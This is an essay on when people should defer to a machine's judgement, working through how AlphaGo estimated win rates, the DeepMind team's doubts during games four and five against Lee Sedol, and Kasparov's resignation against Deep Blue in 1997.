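# Trusting a machine that judges better than its makers: the AlphaGo matches and the problem of deference

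## How AlphaGo judged a position, and what deferring to it means

AlphaGo is a program built by DeepMind, a Google-owned artificial intelligence company in London, to play the board game Go. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one in Seoul. Throughout the last game, AlphaGo estimated that it was winning. Its makers did not believe the estimate because the program had misjudged an earlier game, but the estimate was correct.

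The episode is a small example of a wider problem. In some fields machines now judge better than people, and their users often cannot independently check a particular judgment. If users accept every judgment, they also accept the machine's errors, but if they reject whatever they cannot confirm, they lose the benefit of its better judgment. How much weight a judgment deserves depends partly on how the machine reaches it, and DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in detail.

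### Who is ahead in a game of Go

Go comes from China, is more than 2,500 years old and has over 40 million players, according to *AlphaGo* (2016), Google's blog post announcing the program. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move, but a player who occupies every empty point next to a group of enemy stones captures and removes the group. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent, mostly by surrounding empty space. Black moves first, so White receives points in compensation (7.5 in Seoul), and the half point rules out a draw. The game ends when both players pass or one of them resigns.

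A finished game of Go is scored by counting. In the middle of a game there is much less to count, because most of the territory does not exist yet. A loose line of stones may end up surrounding thirty points, or its owner may have to rescue it, and which happens can depend on a fight in the opposite corner. Bagdis (2007) noted in *A Machine-Learning Approach to Computer Go*, a student paper written when programs still played like amateurs, that judging a position involves patterns that interact across the whole board.

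In Scrabble, the player with more points usually goes on to win. In *Game Over*, a mailing-list thread started by Coulom (2016), Brian Sheppard, who wrote the Scrabble program Maven, remarked that Go had no such ready measure of who is ahead. The Go author Robert Jasiek objected in the same thread that human players have a reasonably accurate theory of positional judgement, and that only computers lacked one. But human judgement also has limits. During the fifth Seoul game, the commentators went back and forth about who was ahead, as DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*.

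No one can judge a Go position by working through every possible continuation. A player has about 250 legal moves to choose from each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. These figures come from *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the *Nature* paper in which DeepMind explained how AlphaGo plays without an exhaustive search.

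### From proposed moves to a win rate

The program in that paper is the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. It has four parts: a policy network, a value network, a fast, crude method of choosing moves, and a tree search that combines them. *A simple analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian, 2016), by the developer of a rival program at Facebook, lists the same four parts. The two networks are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training tunes these weights on examples.

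The policy network proposes moves by assigning a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it to predict the human's next move in roughly 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server. On positions it had not seen, the best version picked the human's move 57.0% of the time. The smaller, faster version that DeepMind used in matches did so 55.4% of the time, and the best result from any other research group was 44.4%. These percentages measure agreement with strong amateurs, who are not always right, so they give little direct evidence of how good the proposed moves are. The search needs this network to provide a short list of moves worth examining.

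The value network estimates who will win as a single number between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. When DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The team then had an improved policy network play against itself and took one position from each of 30 million games. After training on these positions, the value network's error was 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions, so it had learned something that applied to new games. These figures are useful for comparing networks, but they do not show what share of positions a network judged correctly.

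Tree search means looking ahead by exploring many continuations, with most of the effort on the promising ones. AlphaGo does this by running repeated simulations from the current board position. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is Q, the move's average evaluation so far. The other is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the move's probability from the policy network and N is the number of earlier visits to it. AlphaGo therefore tries moves early if the policy network gives them a high probability. As a move's visits add up, its bonus shrinks and its selection depends more on Q.

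Sooner or later the simulation arrives at a position at the edge of the explored tree. AlphaGo scores that position in two ways. The value network supplies its estimate, v. The fast method then plays the game out to the end for both sides, and the result, z, is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This method matches expert moves only 24.2% of the time, but it needs 2 microseconds per move where the policy network needs 3 milliseconds. The program mixes the two scores:

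V = (1 − λ)v + λz

Silver and colleagues set λ, the weight on the play-out, at 0.5. Suppose the value network rates a position at 0.4 and the play-out ends in a loss. The position's score is then V = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. Two more simulations through the same first move might both end in wins, with ratings of 0.2 and −0.4, which give scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The move's Q is the average of the three scores, 0.2.

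AlphaGo's win rate is its own estimate, from 0 to 100%, of its chance of winning from the present position. It equals (Q + 1) / 2, so a Q of 0.2 becomes 60%. AlphaGo resigns when its best Q falls below −0.8, which Silver and colleagues equate with a 10% chance of winning. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, a choice less sensitive to a few unusual results than the move with the highest average.

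The mixture earned its place in testing. A version with the value network alone already beat every other Go program, but the half-and-half version won at least 95% of its games against the variants that used only one kind of score. The team concluded that the two methods complement each other: the value network approximates strong play, while the play-outs reach an actual final score, though by way of weak moves. (The self-taught successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the play-outs, as DeepMind (2017) announced.)

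Go has no dice and no hidden cards, so under perfect play by both sides the winner is already fixed in any position. Silver and colleagues wanted to compute that winner but could not, so their value network estimates how often the improved policy network, playing both sides, goes on to win. A win rate of 70% is therefore a forecast about games between players much like AlphaGo, and Lee Sedol was a different sort of player.

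The version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul worked the same way, with some improvements. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that its networks were larger and that its value network learned from fast games the whole program, including its search, had played against itself. The accuracy figures above are for the earlier version.

### Why sound moves can look slack

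The result z is +1 for any win and −1 for any loss. Neither the value network's training nor the search uses the margin, so a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Suppose one move gives an 80% chance of winning by 20 points, and another gives a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points. The first move has a value of 0.6 and the second 0.98, so AlphaGo plays the second.

In May 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin, according to Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player*. Hassabis explained afterwards that DeepMind had built the program to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin, as relayed in Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player*. A narrow win is therefore weak evidence of how close the game was.

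This makes the program's play hard to read for anyone who counts territory. A leading player can often give up a few points to close off the opponent's last chance, which lowers the score but raises the win rate. AlphaGo made an endgame move of this sort early in the Seoul match, and many commentators called it a mistake. Irpan (2016), in a blog post on the match, called it consolidation and argued that an opponent should start to worry when such a program plays loosely. A commentator on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, went further and suggested that professionals who thought Lee was ahead at first and the game only later shifted to AlphaGo may have misread the board while Lee's chances were slowly falling. The commentator offered this as a conjecture to be tested once stronger programs could review the games.

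Irpan also overstated the case in writing that game programs have an exact measure of their own uncertainty. The 99% in the example averages network outputs and quick play-outs, and it can be wrong. If it is, the 20 points that the program passed up would have been useful. A contributor to the Go forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* made this argument and suggested choosing the move with the larger margin when two moves differ only minutely in win rate, as a buffer against blind spots. This barely lowers the chance of winning if the win rates are accurate, and it helps only against errors small enough for a few extra points to cover.

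AlphaGo may also play strange moves when it is losing. A loss by forty points counts the same as a loss by one, so the program may try wild invasions that a human would find embarrassing. A spectator who sees an odd move therefore cannot tell from the move alone whether the program's estimate of its chances is very high or very low. DeepMind's team could look at the estimated win rate, but they still had to decide whether to believe it.

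### Deference, over-trust and under-trust

To defer to a person or a program is to adopt its judgement, or act on it, because one thinks it the better judge. Acting on a judgement only for some other reason is not deference. In Seoul, Aja Huang, a DeepMind team member and strong amateur player, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Carrying out its moves was not deference, because he had to play whatever it chose, even a move that looked terrible. A team member who concluded from a high win rate on the screen that AlphaGo was winning would have deferred.

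Over-trust means following a machine's judgement when it is wrong and one had reason to doubt it, and under-trust means rejecting its judgement when it is right and one had reason to accept it. Both definitions include the person's reasons, so luck alone doesn't determine whether someone has made either mistake. Someone who follows a reliable program into an error that nobody could have foreseen has not over-trusted it, and someone who ignores a program with a terrible record on the one day it is right has not under-trusted it. The final score of the last Seoul game is therefore not enough to establish that DeepMind's engineers under-trusted AlphaGo, because that also depends on what they had reason to think during the game.

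One good reason to accept a judge's stated probabilities is a record of calibration. A judge is calibrated when its stated chances match how often the outcomes occur, so about 70 in 100 of the games it rates at 70% end in a win. Because calibration is measured over many judgements together, it can hide errors in a few of them. Suppose a program rates 1,000 positions, each from a different game, at 90% and wins 900 of those games. Its overall record matches its ratings perfectly, but 50 of the positions might contain a rare kind of fight, and the program might have won only 10 of those 50. Anyone who can recognise that kind of fight has reason to doubt a 90% rating when such a fight comes up, however good the overall record.

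It also takes many games to establish whether AlphaGo's win rates are calibrated. AlphaGo may give a hundred high win rates over a hundred moves, but they all concern one game with one result, so the five games in Seoul provided only five results. Successive positions differ by a single stone. This overlap led the first value network to memorise its training games, and it also means that an error at move 80 can easily persist at move 120. A steady win rate is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is correct.

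A developer can do better with thousands of games. AlphaGo Zero resigned hopeless games during training to save computing time, but the team turned resignation off in a tenth of its games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the resignation threshold was then set automatically so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned. This procedure tests only the program's low estimates of its chance of winning, and only against an opponent that plays the same way.

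### The move, the evaluation and the result

A person may be unable to check the move, the evaluation behind it, or the final result. Each calls for a different kind of evidence, and a person who cannot check one may still be able to check another reliably.

Players can check some moves by reading ahead. If a move captures a group by force, a professional can work through the replies and confirm it. Many moves have no such proof. In the second Seoul game, commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Sometimes an expert can provide a check of a sort sooner, by recognising the better move once he has seen it. In an informal game in 2015, Fan Hui answered AlphaGo with one move, but in his commentary after the game he preferred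 the reply that the program had predicted.

The evaluation is harder to inspect. AlphaGo's developers can display the line of play that the search visited most, and they can compare the value network's average with the play-outs' average. But the win rate summarizes many simulations, and the displayed line is only one path through them. The value network's estimate comes from layers of weights, without an explanation. Someone who suspects that the program has misread a fight can study the fight, but is then relying on human reading to check the machine's.

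Anyone who knows the rules of Go can tell who won a game, either by counting the board at the end or because a player resigned. Much expert work can't be checked this easily. A doctor who overrules a program's advice and treats the patient differently may never learn what the advice would have led to. In Seoul everybody knew who had won by the end of the day, which makes these matches an unusually clear case for studying trust in a machine's judgement.

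The result of a game is only weak evidence of how well AlphaGo judged a position, because either player can make a mistake afterward. If AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning at 90% and then wins, the win is consistent with the estimate, but AlphaGo would also have won half the time if its true chance had been 50%.

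## Games four and five in Seoul: what AlphaGo reported and what its makers believed

DeepMind's engineers arrived in Seoul expecting AlphaGo to misjudge some positions badly. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, recalled in a 2020 podcast interview that the program had developed a "delusion" in about one game in five. The team used the word for a misjudgement of a position that lasts for many moves, tens of them by Silver's account. AlphaGo seemed to play far above any human level except in games with a delusion. An interviewer for Communications of the ACM later described delusions as persistent holes in the program's evaluation, and asked how DeepMind had dealt with them in AlphaZero, a successor.

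Greg Kohs's documentary *AlphaGo* (2017) follows the team through the weeks before the match. Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact* is a machine transcript of the film, with some garbled lines and no speakers' names. In the film, Fan Hui, who advised the team after losing to AlphaGo in October 2015, describes playing the program morning and afternoon until he found a big weakness. A team member then says that AlphaGo could be completely wrong about whether a group of stones was alive or dead, meaning whether its owner could save it from capture. A dead group and the space around it count for the other side, so an error about a large group can reverse the judgement of who is ahead.

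In an evaluation match shortly before the trip, AlphaGo won one game and lost another. A team member said the loss would have made them look extremely foolish in public. The engineers tried several fixes, ran out of time, and took version 18 to Seoul with the weakness still in it.

Just before the first game, each member of the team held up fingers to show how many games they expected AlphaGo to win. The guesses varied widely. Silver predicted 4–1, because one delusion in five games suggested one loss in five. If each game independently has a 20% chance of a delusion, and AlphaGo loses exactly the games in which one occurs, then 4–1 is the most likely score. Its probability is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%, slightly ahead of 5–0 at 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

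The figure of a delusion in one game out of five comes only from Silver's recollection four years after the match. The 4–1 score is weak evidence for it, because a rate of one game in ten would have produced the same score about 33% of the time. The film confirms that the team feared delusions before the match, but nobody in it gives a number.

Outsiders had less information. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. Irpan thought AlphaGo might win 5–0. That prediction relied on the program's estimates being sound, and the team knew they would be wrong in some games.

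### Moves 37 and 167

AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March. It played Black in the second, and its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn at an early age to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. The move felt like a mistake to the announcers and many of the Go players in the room, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). Silver recalled that some of them wondered whether Aja Huang had put the stone in the wrong place.

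A member of the team looked up the policy network's estimate for the move, which the film gives as a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play there. This matched the professionals' view that it was not a human move, but AlphaGo's search chose it anyway. Later analysis supports the choice. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviewed the game with KataGo, a freely available Go program stronger than any human player. KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange of moves.

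Late in the game, AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. The professional An Younggil suggested afterwards that such a slack-looking move might be better understood as a declaration of victory. A DeepMind researcher had similarly told the commentators during the broadcast that a slow-looking move may indicate a high win rate. But move 167 is a weaker example than move 37. AlphaGo won, but a move can be a mistake without losing the game. The explanation also doesn't reassure anyone who doubts AlphaGo's estimate of its win rate.

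According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo's estimates had pointed to victory from the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Lee said he had never felt ahead. So the team had seen the program judge the position firmly and correctly when the commentators could not.

In game three, AlphaGo's win rate was very high by move 50 and kept climbing, and the team felt comfortable. Then Lee started a complicated ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing on the same point. Silver recalled that earlier Go programs had never handled a double ko correctly, and that the team did not know whether AlphaGo would cope. Their doubts were reasonable given that history, but AlphaGo handled the fight perfectly and won the match with two games to spare.

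### Game four: an estimate that was wrong for eight moves

On 13 March Lee played White. AlphaGo had built a large framework in the centre that looked likely to become territory, and commentators had begun to think Lee's position was hopeless. At move 78 Lee wedged a stone into the middle of the framework. Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, called it a divine move and admitted he had not foreseen it.

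Hassabis posted messages on Twitter during the game. The first, quoted in 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo*, put the trouble at move 87. He soon corrected this, writing that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79, in reply to the wedge, and that the mistake had shown up in its evaluation only around move 87. In a further message, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he explained that by the program "thinking" and "realising" he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87.

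AlphaGo played the odd-numbered moves, so it made moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 before the value network's output fell. Until then, anyone watching that output would have seen nothing wrong. The 70% figure excludes the play-outs, which also count towards the win rate, and Hassabis gave no separate figure for them.

The film shows the control room as AlphaGo's estimate fell. Someone calls it the sharpest drop yet. Someone else asks whether anything strange has happened in the system and is told that it all looks normal. Meanwhile, AlphaGo made a run of very bad moves, from 87 to 101. One team member recalls seeing strange moves and knowing that AlphaGo had somehow gone "crazy", without knowing why. Someone in the room reads out an estimate of about 45%, and later one of 18.2%. AlphaGo then resigned at move 180. Its threshold for resigning in Seoul was 20%, twice the one in the 2016 *Nature* paper.

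Nobody in the film doubts these low numbers. People on the team could see that AlphaGo's moves were bad, and they heard the commentators say so, which was consistent with the program's low estimate. In game five, two days later, the estimate did not match what the team saw.

Between the two games the team looked for the cause. In one scene they look up the policy network's probability for move 78 and find 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000, which a speaker rounds to one human in ten thousand. The search gives each unexplored move a bonus proportional to this probability, so a move rated at 10% would have started with a bonus about 1,400 times as large. The program had therefore spent little effort considering that Lee might play there. David Ormerod of the website Go Game Guru similarly suggested at the time that a tree search saves effort by neglecting unpromising lines, and that sometimes one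 of those lines is the important one.

This explains why the move came as a surprise, but it does not fully explain the loss. AlphaGo had found move 37 in the second game despite a probability almost as low. Once Lee's stone was on the board, AlphaGo no longer had to predict it and could spend its thinking time on the actual position. It still chose a bad reply and rated its chances at about 70%, so part of the problem must have been how it judged the positions that followed the wedge.

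One member of the team argued in the same scene that AlphaGo could not really have been winning before move 78, because otherwise it would have had the right responses. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) suggests otherwise. In its review, KataGo's continuation after move 78 keeps AlphaGo's side comfortably ahead. If that is correct, AlphaGo still had a good position after Lee's move and lost it with its reply.

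Both views can be right, because they measure different things. KataGo's lead reflects what a stronger player could have done with AlphaGo's stones. The value network's estimate is a forecast for players like AlphaGo, which was about to make a mistake. Just before the reply, 70% may have been a reasonable judgement of the board, but it was probably too high as a forecast of AlphaGo's own result. After the reply, it was too high in both senses.

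In a statement to the press that evening, published by beSUCCESS, Silver said that AlphaGo improves by playing against itself, so it is hard to say when and where the holes in its knowledge will occur, and hard to find them through internal evaluation alone. The team had an idea of how often delusions happened, but no way to recognise the next one. It made no repairs before the last game. According to a post in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a developer said during the broadcast of game two that the same version would play the entire match.

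### Game five: the win rate

Lee asked to play Black in the last game, having already won as White. AlphaGo therefore played the even-numbered moves.

Six months after the match, DeepMind published commentaries on all five games. They include AlphaGo's real-time assessments, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016), so the win rates were calculated during play. Fan Hui wrote the commentaries with help from two top Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The account below comes from their commentary *Game 5*.

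| Move | AlphaGo's win rate | What had happened on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | AlphaGo protected a corner after an exchange in its favour |
| 58 | almost unchanged | A group of AlphaGo's stones died |
| 68 | above 70% | AlphaGo had made a large profit at the bottom |
| 80 | 76% | Lee had chosen safety over a push into the centre |
| 90 | 84% | Lee's attempts to reduce AlphaGo's area had backfired |
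| 106 | 86% | AlphaGo protected another corner |
| 144 | 92% | AlphaGo had a small lead with the endgame to come |

None of these figures is below 50%. But they are only six readings from a game of 280 moves, and DeepMind's own commentator chose them, so the win rate could have dipped between them. Fan also had access to the data around move 58, where a dip would matter most, and reports that the win rate hardly changed there.

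The trouble started with a fight in which AlphaGo cut at move 48. By move 57 Lee was in difficulty, and many live commentators had found a strong continuation for AlphaGo, which was to connect its stones so that Lee could not kill them. AlphaGo instead exchanged move 58 for Lee's move 59, and its group died. Fan writes that Lee had gone "from hell to paradise".

Two moves later AlphaGo recovered some of its loss with a very large move at the bottom. Earlier in the game Lee could have refuted this move, but now the refutation would have let AlphaGo bring the dead stones back to life. By move 68 AlphaGo had shut Lee into a corner and built a strong wall facing the rest of the board. Fan thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to decide the game in the fight, but was by no means behind.

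Lee was pleased too, according to Fan, and still enjoying the profit from the captured group. Fan suspects that this feeling led to Lee's worst decision of the game. At move 79 Lee turned back to make a group safe, when extending into the centre to fight would have been much more typical. If Fan is right, Lee misjudged the position in the same direction as the engineers in the control room. But Fan was guessing at Lee's state of mind, and he already knew how the game ended.

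### What the team believed

The death of AlphaGo's group reminded viewers of game four. Michael Redmond, the professional who commentated in English, thought move 48 looked like a mistake and compared it with the one in the middle of game four, the World Economic Forum (2016) reported. Redmond also suggested that AlphaGo might have overlooked a sequence called the tombstone squeeze. Human players learn it as a pattern, but working it out from scratch takes a long calculation. Another commentator joked that AlphaGo was remembering game four and getting upset, according to BuzzFeed News' *Why It's A Good Thing That A Machine Just Beat A Human*.

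DeepMind's engineers were also alarmed because they knew that a delusion typically involved a mistake about whether a group was alive. They had just seen AlphaGo play on in a fight until its group was dead, without any change in its win rate. In game four, the value network's output had also stayed high for several moves after the fatal mistake. One speaker in the film says of this stage that maybe the weakness had come back.

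During the game, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, announced that AlphaGo had made a "bad mistake" early on. After the win, he celebrated its comeback from "the initial big mistake" in a message that Fortune's *Google AI DeepMind wins final Go match* (2016) reproduces. But AlphaGo's published win rates never put it behind, so Hassabis was still describing the game as the human experts saw it.

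Hassabis became more cautious within the day. DW quotes him as saying after the game that "it seemed" AlphaGo had made quite a big mistake. In the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, which gives a slightly different version of what appears to be the same remark, he attributes that judgement to the commentators. It also reports that the team found the game very stressful. In DeepMind's official match report, Hassabis went further and wrote that the move had looked like a mistake but might have been a creative and effective new one.

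Silver gave a more dramatic account in 2020. He said the whole team firmly believed that AlphaGo was suffering from another delusion and that something was going terribly wrong. AlphaGo predicted a win throughout, but the team realised only in the last few moves that it really was winning.

This account does not quite match the messages from the day. Someone who wrote of a comeback believed that AlphaGo had fallen behind and then recovered, and could have begun to accept its high win rate midway through the game. In Silver's version, the team rejected the win rate almost to the end. Silver was recalling the game four years later to make a point, and could easily have simplified what happened. He also attributes one belief to a group whose members had disagreed widely when they predicted the score of the match.

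However, the film gives Silver a good deal of support. A team member says they thought AlphaGo was wrong about the position "the whole game", and were very worried it would start to play garbage and lose embarrassingly. In the same part of the film someone says "91% certain now". If that was the win rate, and the win rate rose steadily, the remark was made somewhere between moves 106 and 144. The film's editors may have rearranged the scenes, so the transcript can't establish who still doubted AlphaGo at that moment. But it makes it likely that the disbelief lasted well beyond the fight at move 58.

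The film also shows what changed their minds. Late in the game, news arrives in the control room that the Korean commentators consider AlphaGo the winner. People ask who said so and repeat the news to each other. One of them remarks that they do not know the score and have no idea what is going on. AlphaGo's win rate had been above 80% for a long time by then, and the engineers could check it whenever they liked. But they found the Korean professionals' opinion more convincing, and so deferred to human experts on a question they had built the program to judge better than human experts.

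This has some merit. The Korean professionals had reached their view without using AlphaGo's networks, so a delusion in AlphaGo would not have affected them. Their agreement was new evidence in a way that another high reading from AlphaGo was not. By this stage they could also count most of the territory, which made their verdict much more reliable than it was at move 58. The game went on for another hundred moves after the last large exchange at move 180, but Fan writes that Lee was still a few points behind after that exchange and must have known that the game was lost.

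### Whether move 58 was an error

AlphaGo's victory does not prove that its win rate was right at move 58, because Lee made a serious mistake at move 79 that AlphaGo might have needed. According to AlphaGo's analysis, if Lee had extended into the centre instead, AlphaGo would have attacked and Lee would probably have saved something. In Fan's words, the outcome would have remained uncertain.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that move 58 was bad with the claim that AlphaGo was losing after it. Suppose the connection the commentators had found would have given AlphaGo an 85% chance of winning, and move 58 left it with 60%. Then move 58 was a large error, but AlphaGo was still the favourite. Fan takes roughly this view, calling the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move but adding that White was not behind.

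The steady win rate does not show whether the move was bad. If AlphaGo had underestimated the strength of the connection, its win rate before move 58 would not have included that possibility, so the rate would not have dropped when the chance passed. Fan takes the steady rate as a sign that AlphaGo was not confused as it had been in game four, but a program that has misjudged a fight can also give a steady rate, as the value network did from move 79 of that game until shortly before move 87. The stronger evidence against a second delusion is that no collapse followed. AlphaGo's win rate rose from move 58 to move 144, through a long series of exchanges that would probably have exposed a mistake about a large group.

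Estimates from outside the program are more useful here, and they conflict. Jasiek, who writes about positional judgement, counted territory in the position after the sacrifice and concluded that AlphaGo had at least a small lead. His estimate supports the win rate because it does not depend on AlphaGo's networks. He also called AlphaGo's strategy superb, but that follows less clearly, since a player can be slightly ahead after missing a chance to be far ahead.

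Ormerod and An Younggil reached the opposite conclusion for Go Game Guru. They wrote that the moves from 48 to 58 wasted useful possibilities and let Lee take the lead, and that AlphaGo had only drawn level by move 90. AlphaGo's estimated win rate at move 90 was 84%. Redmond said it was difficult to tell when AlphaGo was ahead or behind.

A KataGo analysis of the position after move 59 would be a better test than any of these. KataGo is far stronger than the people who have judged move 58 so far, and AI Sensei's reviews of the two earlier games show how much its analysis can change. The analysis supported move 37, which experts had first taken for a mistake, and KataGo kept a comfortable lead against move 78, which they had admired as the winning move. But KataGo learned Go by methods similar to AlphaGo's and might share some of its errors, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence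 than disagreement.

AlphaGo probably played the fight badly but was not losing afterwards. If so, Hassabis was right to announce a bad mistake, but the belief that AlphaGo had fallen behind was false. There is much less doubt that AlphaGo was ahead by move 144. It estimated its chance of winning at 92%, and according to the commentary, its small lead was safe because its endgame analysis is trustworthy.

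### The lesson Silver drew

Silver said the team had learned "yet again" from AlphaGo in this game that the makers of a system must have faith in it once it exceeds their own ability and judgement: "you have to trust in them to know better than you, the designer."

In the film, a team member says that none of them knew Go well enough to judge accurately what AlphaGo was doing. That is a good reason for the engineers to give their own impressions of the board little weight, but it does not follow that they should have believed the win rate. They could have concluded that they did not know who was winning. They also had more than their own impressions to go on, because Redmond and other professionals thought that AlphaGo had made a mistake, and the team had its own record of AlphaGo's delusions.

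Game four does not fit Silver's version well. AlphaGo was a far better player than its designers in that game too, yet an engineer who followed the lesson at move 79 would have believed its estimate of about a 70% chance of winning until the number fell. AlphaGo was equally superior in both games, so its superiority was no guide to whether an estimate could be trusted. The team needed some sign that distinguishes a delusion from a correct judgement that looks strange, and Silver had said after game four that such holes were hard to locate. How much the team should have doubted AlphaGo in game five is a question of probability, given one delusion in about five games.

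The fifth game shows that a team can build a program, know its faults in detail, have its estimate on a screen, and still disbelieve it when it is right. One game can't show how often this happens, or whether always believing AlphaGo would have been a better policy. In Seoul that policy would have worked in games two, three and five and failed for part of game four, but those are far too few games to judge it by. The story is also easier to tell as a lesson about faith because AlphaGo won. If Lee had extended at move 79 and gone on to win, the team, with the same doubts, would probably have remembered the game as the second time they caught a delusion.

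The team's distrust had almost no effect on the match, because AlphaGo chose every move, Huang placed the stones, and a fixed threshold determined when AlphaGo would resign. In game five, the engineers' disbelief made them anxious for several hours and led Hassabis to tell the public that the game was going worse than AlphaGo's own figures indicated. If the team had been able to intervene, they might have resigned after AlphaGo's group died, to avoid an embarrassing finish, and given up a game that it went on to win. In game four, the power to intervene would have been useful only to someone who could find a better reply to Lee's wedge within AlphaGo's thinking time, and nobody on the team played Go at that level.

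## Kasparov against Deep Blue in 1997: a player who credited the machine with too much

The best-known case of someone believing a machine that was wrong comes from chess. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a six-game match in New York to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, by 3½–2½. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. In the second game he resigned in a position that analysts soon judged to be a draw, and he later explained that he had not thought such a strong machine would allow a draw. According to a popular story, this belief came from a software fault in the first game, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence about the resignation.

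Deep Blue relied on calculation far more than AlphaGo did. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), two computer scientists who watched the match, report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that it examined about 200 million positions a second. It rated the positions it reached using a scoring formula that grandmasters had helped tune. Its main limit was its search horizon, which is how far ahead it could look in the time available. Kasparov saw the machine's moves and how long they took, but not its scores. IBM had also kept the new version's games from him before the match.

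### The rook move in game one

Kasparov won the first game. His pawns were always going to decide it, according to a chess column in The Independent that month. At move 44 Deep Blue could still have held out for a while, but it moved a rook to a square where the rook did nothing to stop the pawns, and the IBM team resigned a move later.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's designers, explained the move in his book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002). Programmers quote the passages in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum thread with Hyatt. Hsu wrote that the program had chosen a different rook move, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it play this one. The same bug, related to how the program managed its clock, had already made a smaller version of Deep Blue throw away a pawn in a training match. A colleague fixed it that night. Murray Campbell, another designer,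 gave a matching account in Foo's radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014). Both men worked for IBM, but engineers have little reason to invent an embarrassing fault, and the earlier incident makes their explanation more credible.

It is less certain how Kasparov's side interpreted the move. According to a 2002 Slashdot review of Hsu's book, Kasparov's team spent the whole night on it and concluded that Deep Blue had rejected the natural move because it had found that move would lead to checkmate many moves later. This inference is reasonable if the machine always plays the best move it has found. But if a move is random, the same reasoning goes badly wrong, because the worse the move looks, the more deeply an observer will assume the machine calculated.

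Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, seems to have reasoned similarly many years later. He at first dismissed the idea that the move was random. Another participant in the thread pointed out that Hyatt's own analysis had treated the rook move as possibly the best available, which would have required Deep Blue to search extremely deep. After seeing Hsu's words, Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug.

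*The Signal and the Noise* (2012), by the statistician Nate Silver, who had interviewed Campbell, popularized the claim that this misreading unsettled Kasparov and made him lose the match. Andy Boyd, of the University of Houston, quotes Silver's view that Kasparov took the strange move for "a sign of superior intelligence". Klint Finley, writing for Wired in 2012, called the bug a revelation, although Hsu had published an account of it ten years earlier. Finley also linked the bug to a move that a grandmaster had praised as "incredibly refined", but that move came from game two, and no one on the IBM team has attributed it to a bug.

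Campbell was more careful than the people who retold his story. He told Foo that he had only heard about the night of analysis. He suggested that Kasparov had overestimated the machine, but said this was a theory and he did not know whether it was true. Kasparov replied through his longtime aide, Mig Greengard, that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had not affected him.

Evidence from the time gives some support to Kasparov's denial that a bug had fooled him, though a champion might well deny it anyway. Schaeffer and Plaat describe an exuberant Kasparov answering the audience's questions after game one, and they thought Deep Blue had played exactly as he expected. In the next game he kept to his plan of steering for closed positions, in which locked pawns limit the pieces and computers had a reputation for playing badly. It is quite possible that his assistants puzzled over the rook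 move all night and that he was still confident in the morning.

### The resignation in game two

Deep Blue played White in game two and gradually restricted Kasparov's position. Around move 36, it could have gone after pawns with its queen, as most programs of the time would have. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns and then put a bishop on e4, which ended Kasparov's chances of counterattacking. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had set a trap that computers always fell for, and was disoriented when Deep Blue avoided it.

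At move 43 Kasparov put the king in check, and Deep Blue, playing White, moved it towards the centre instead of into the corner. On its next move Deep Blue attacked Kasparov's queen with a rook, and he resigned.

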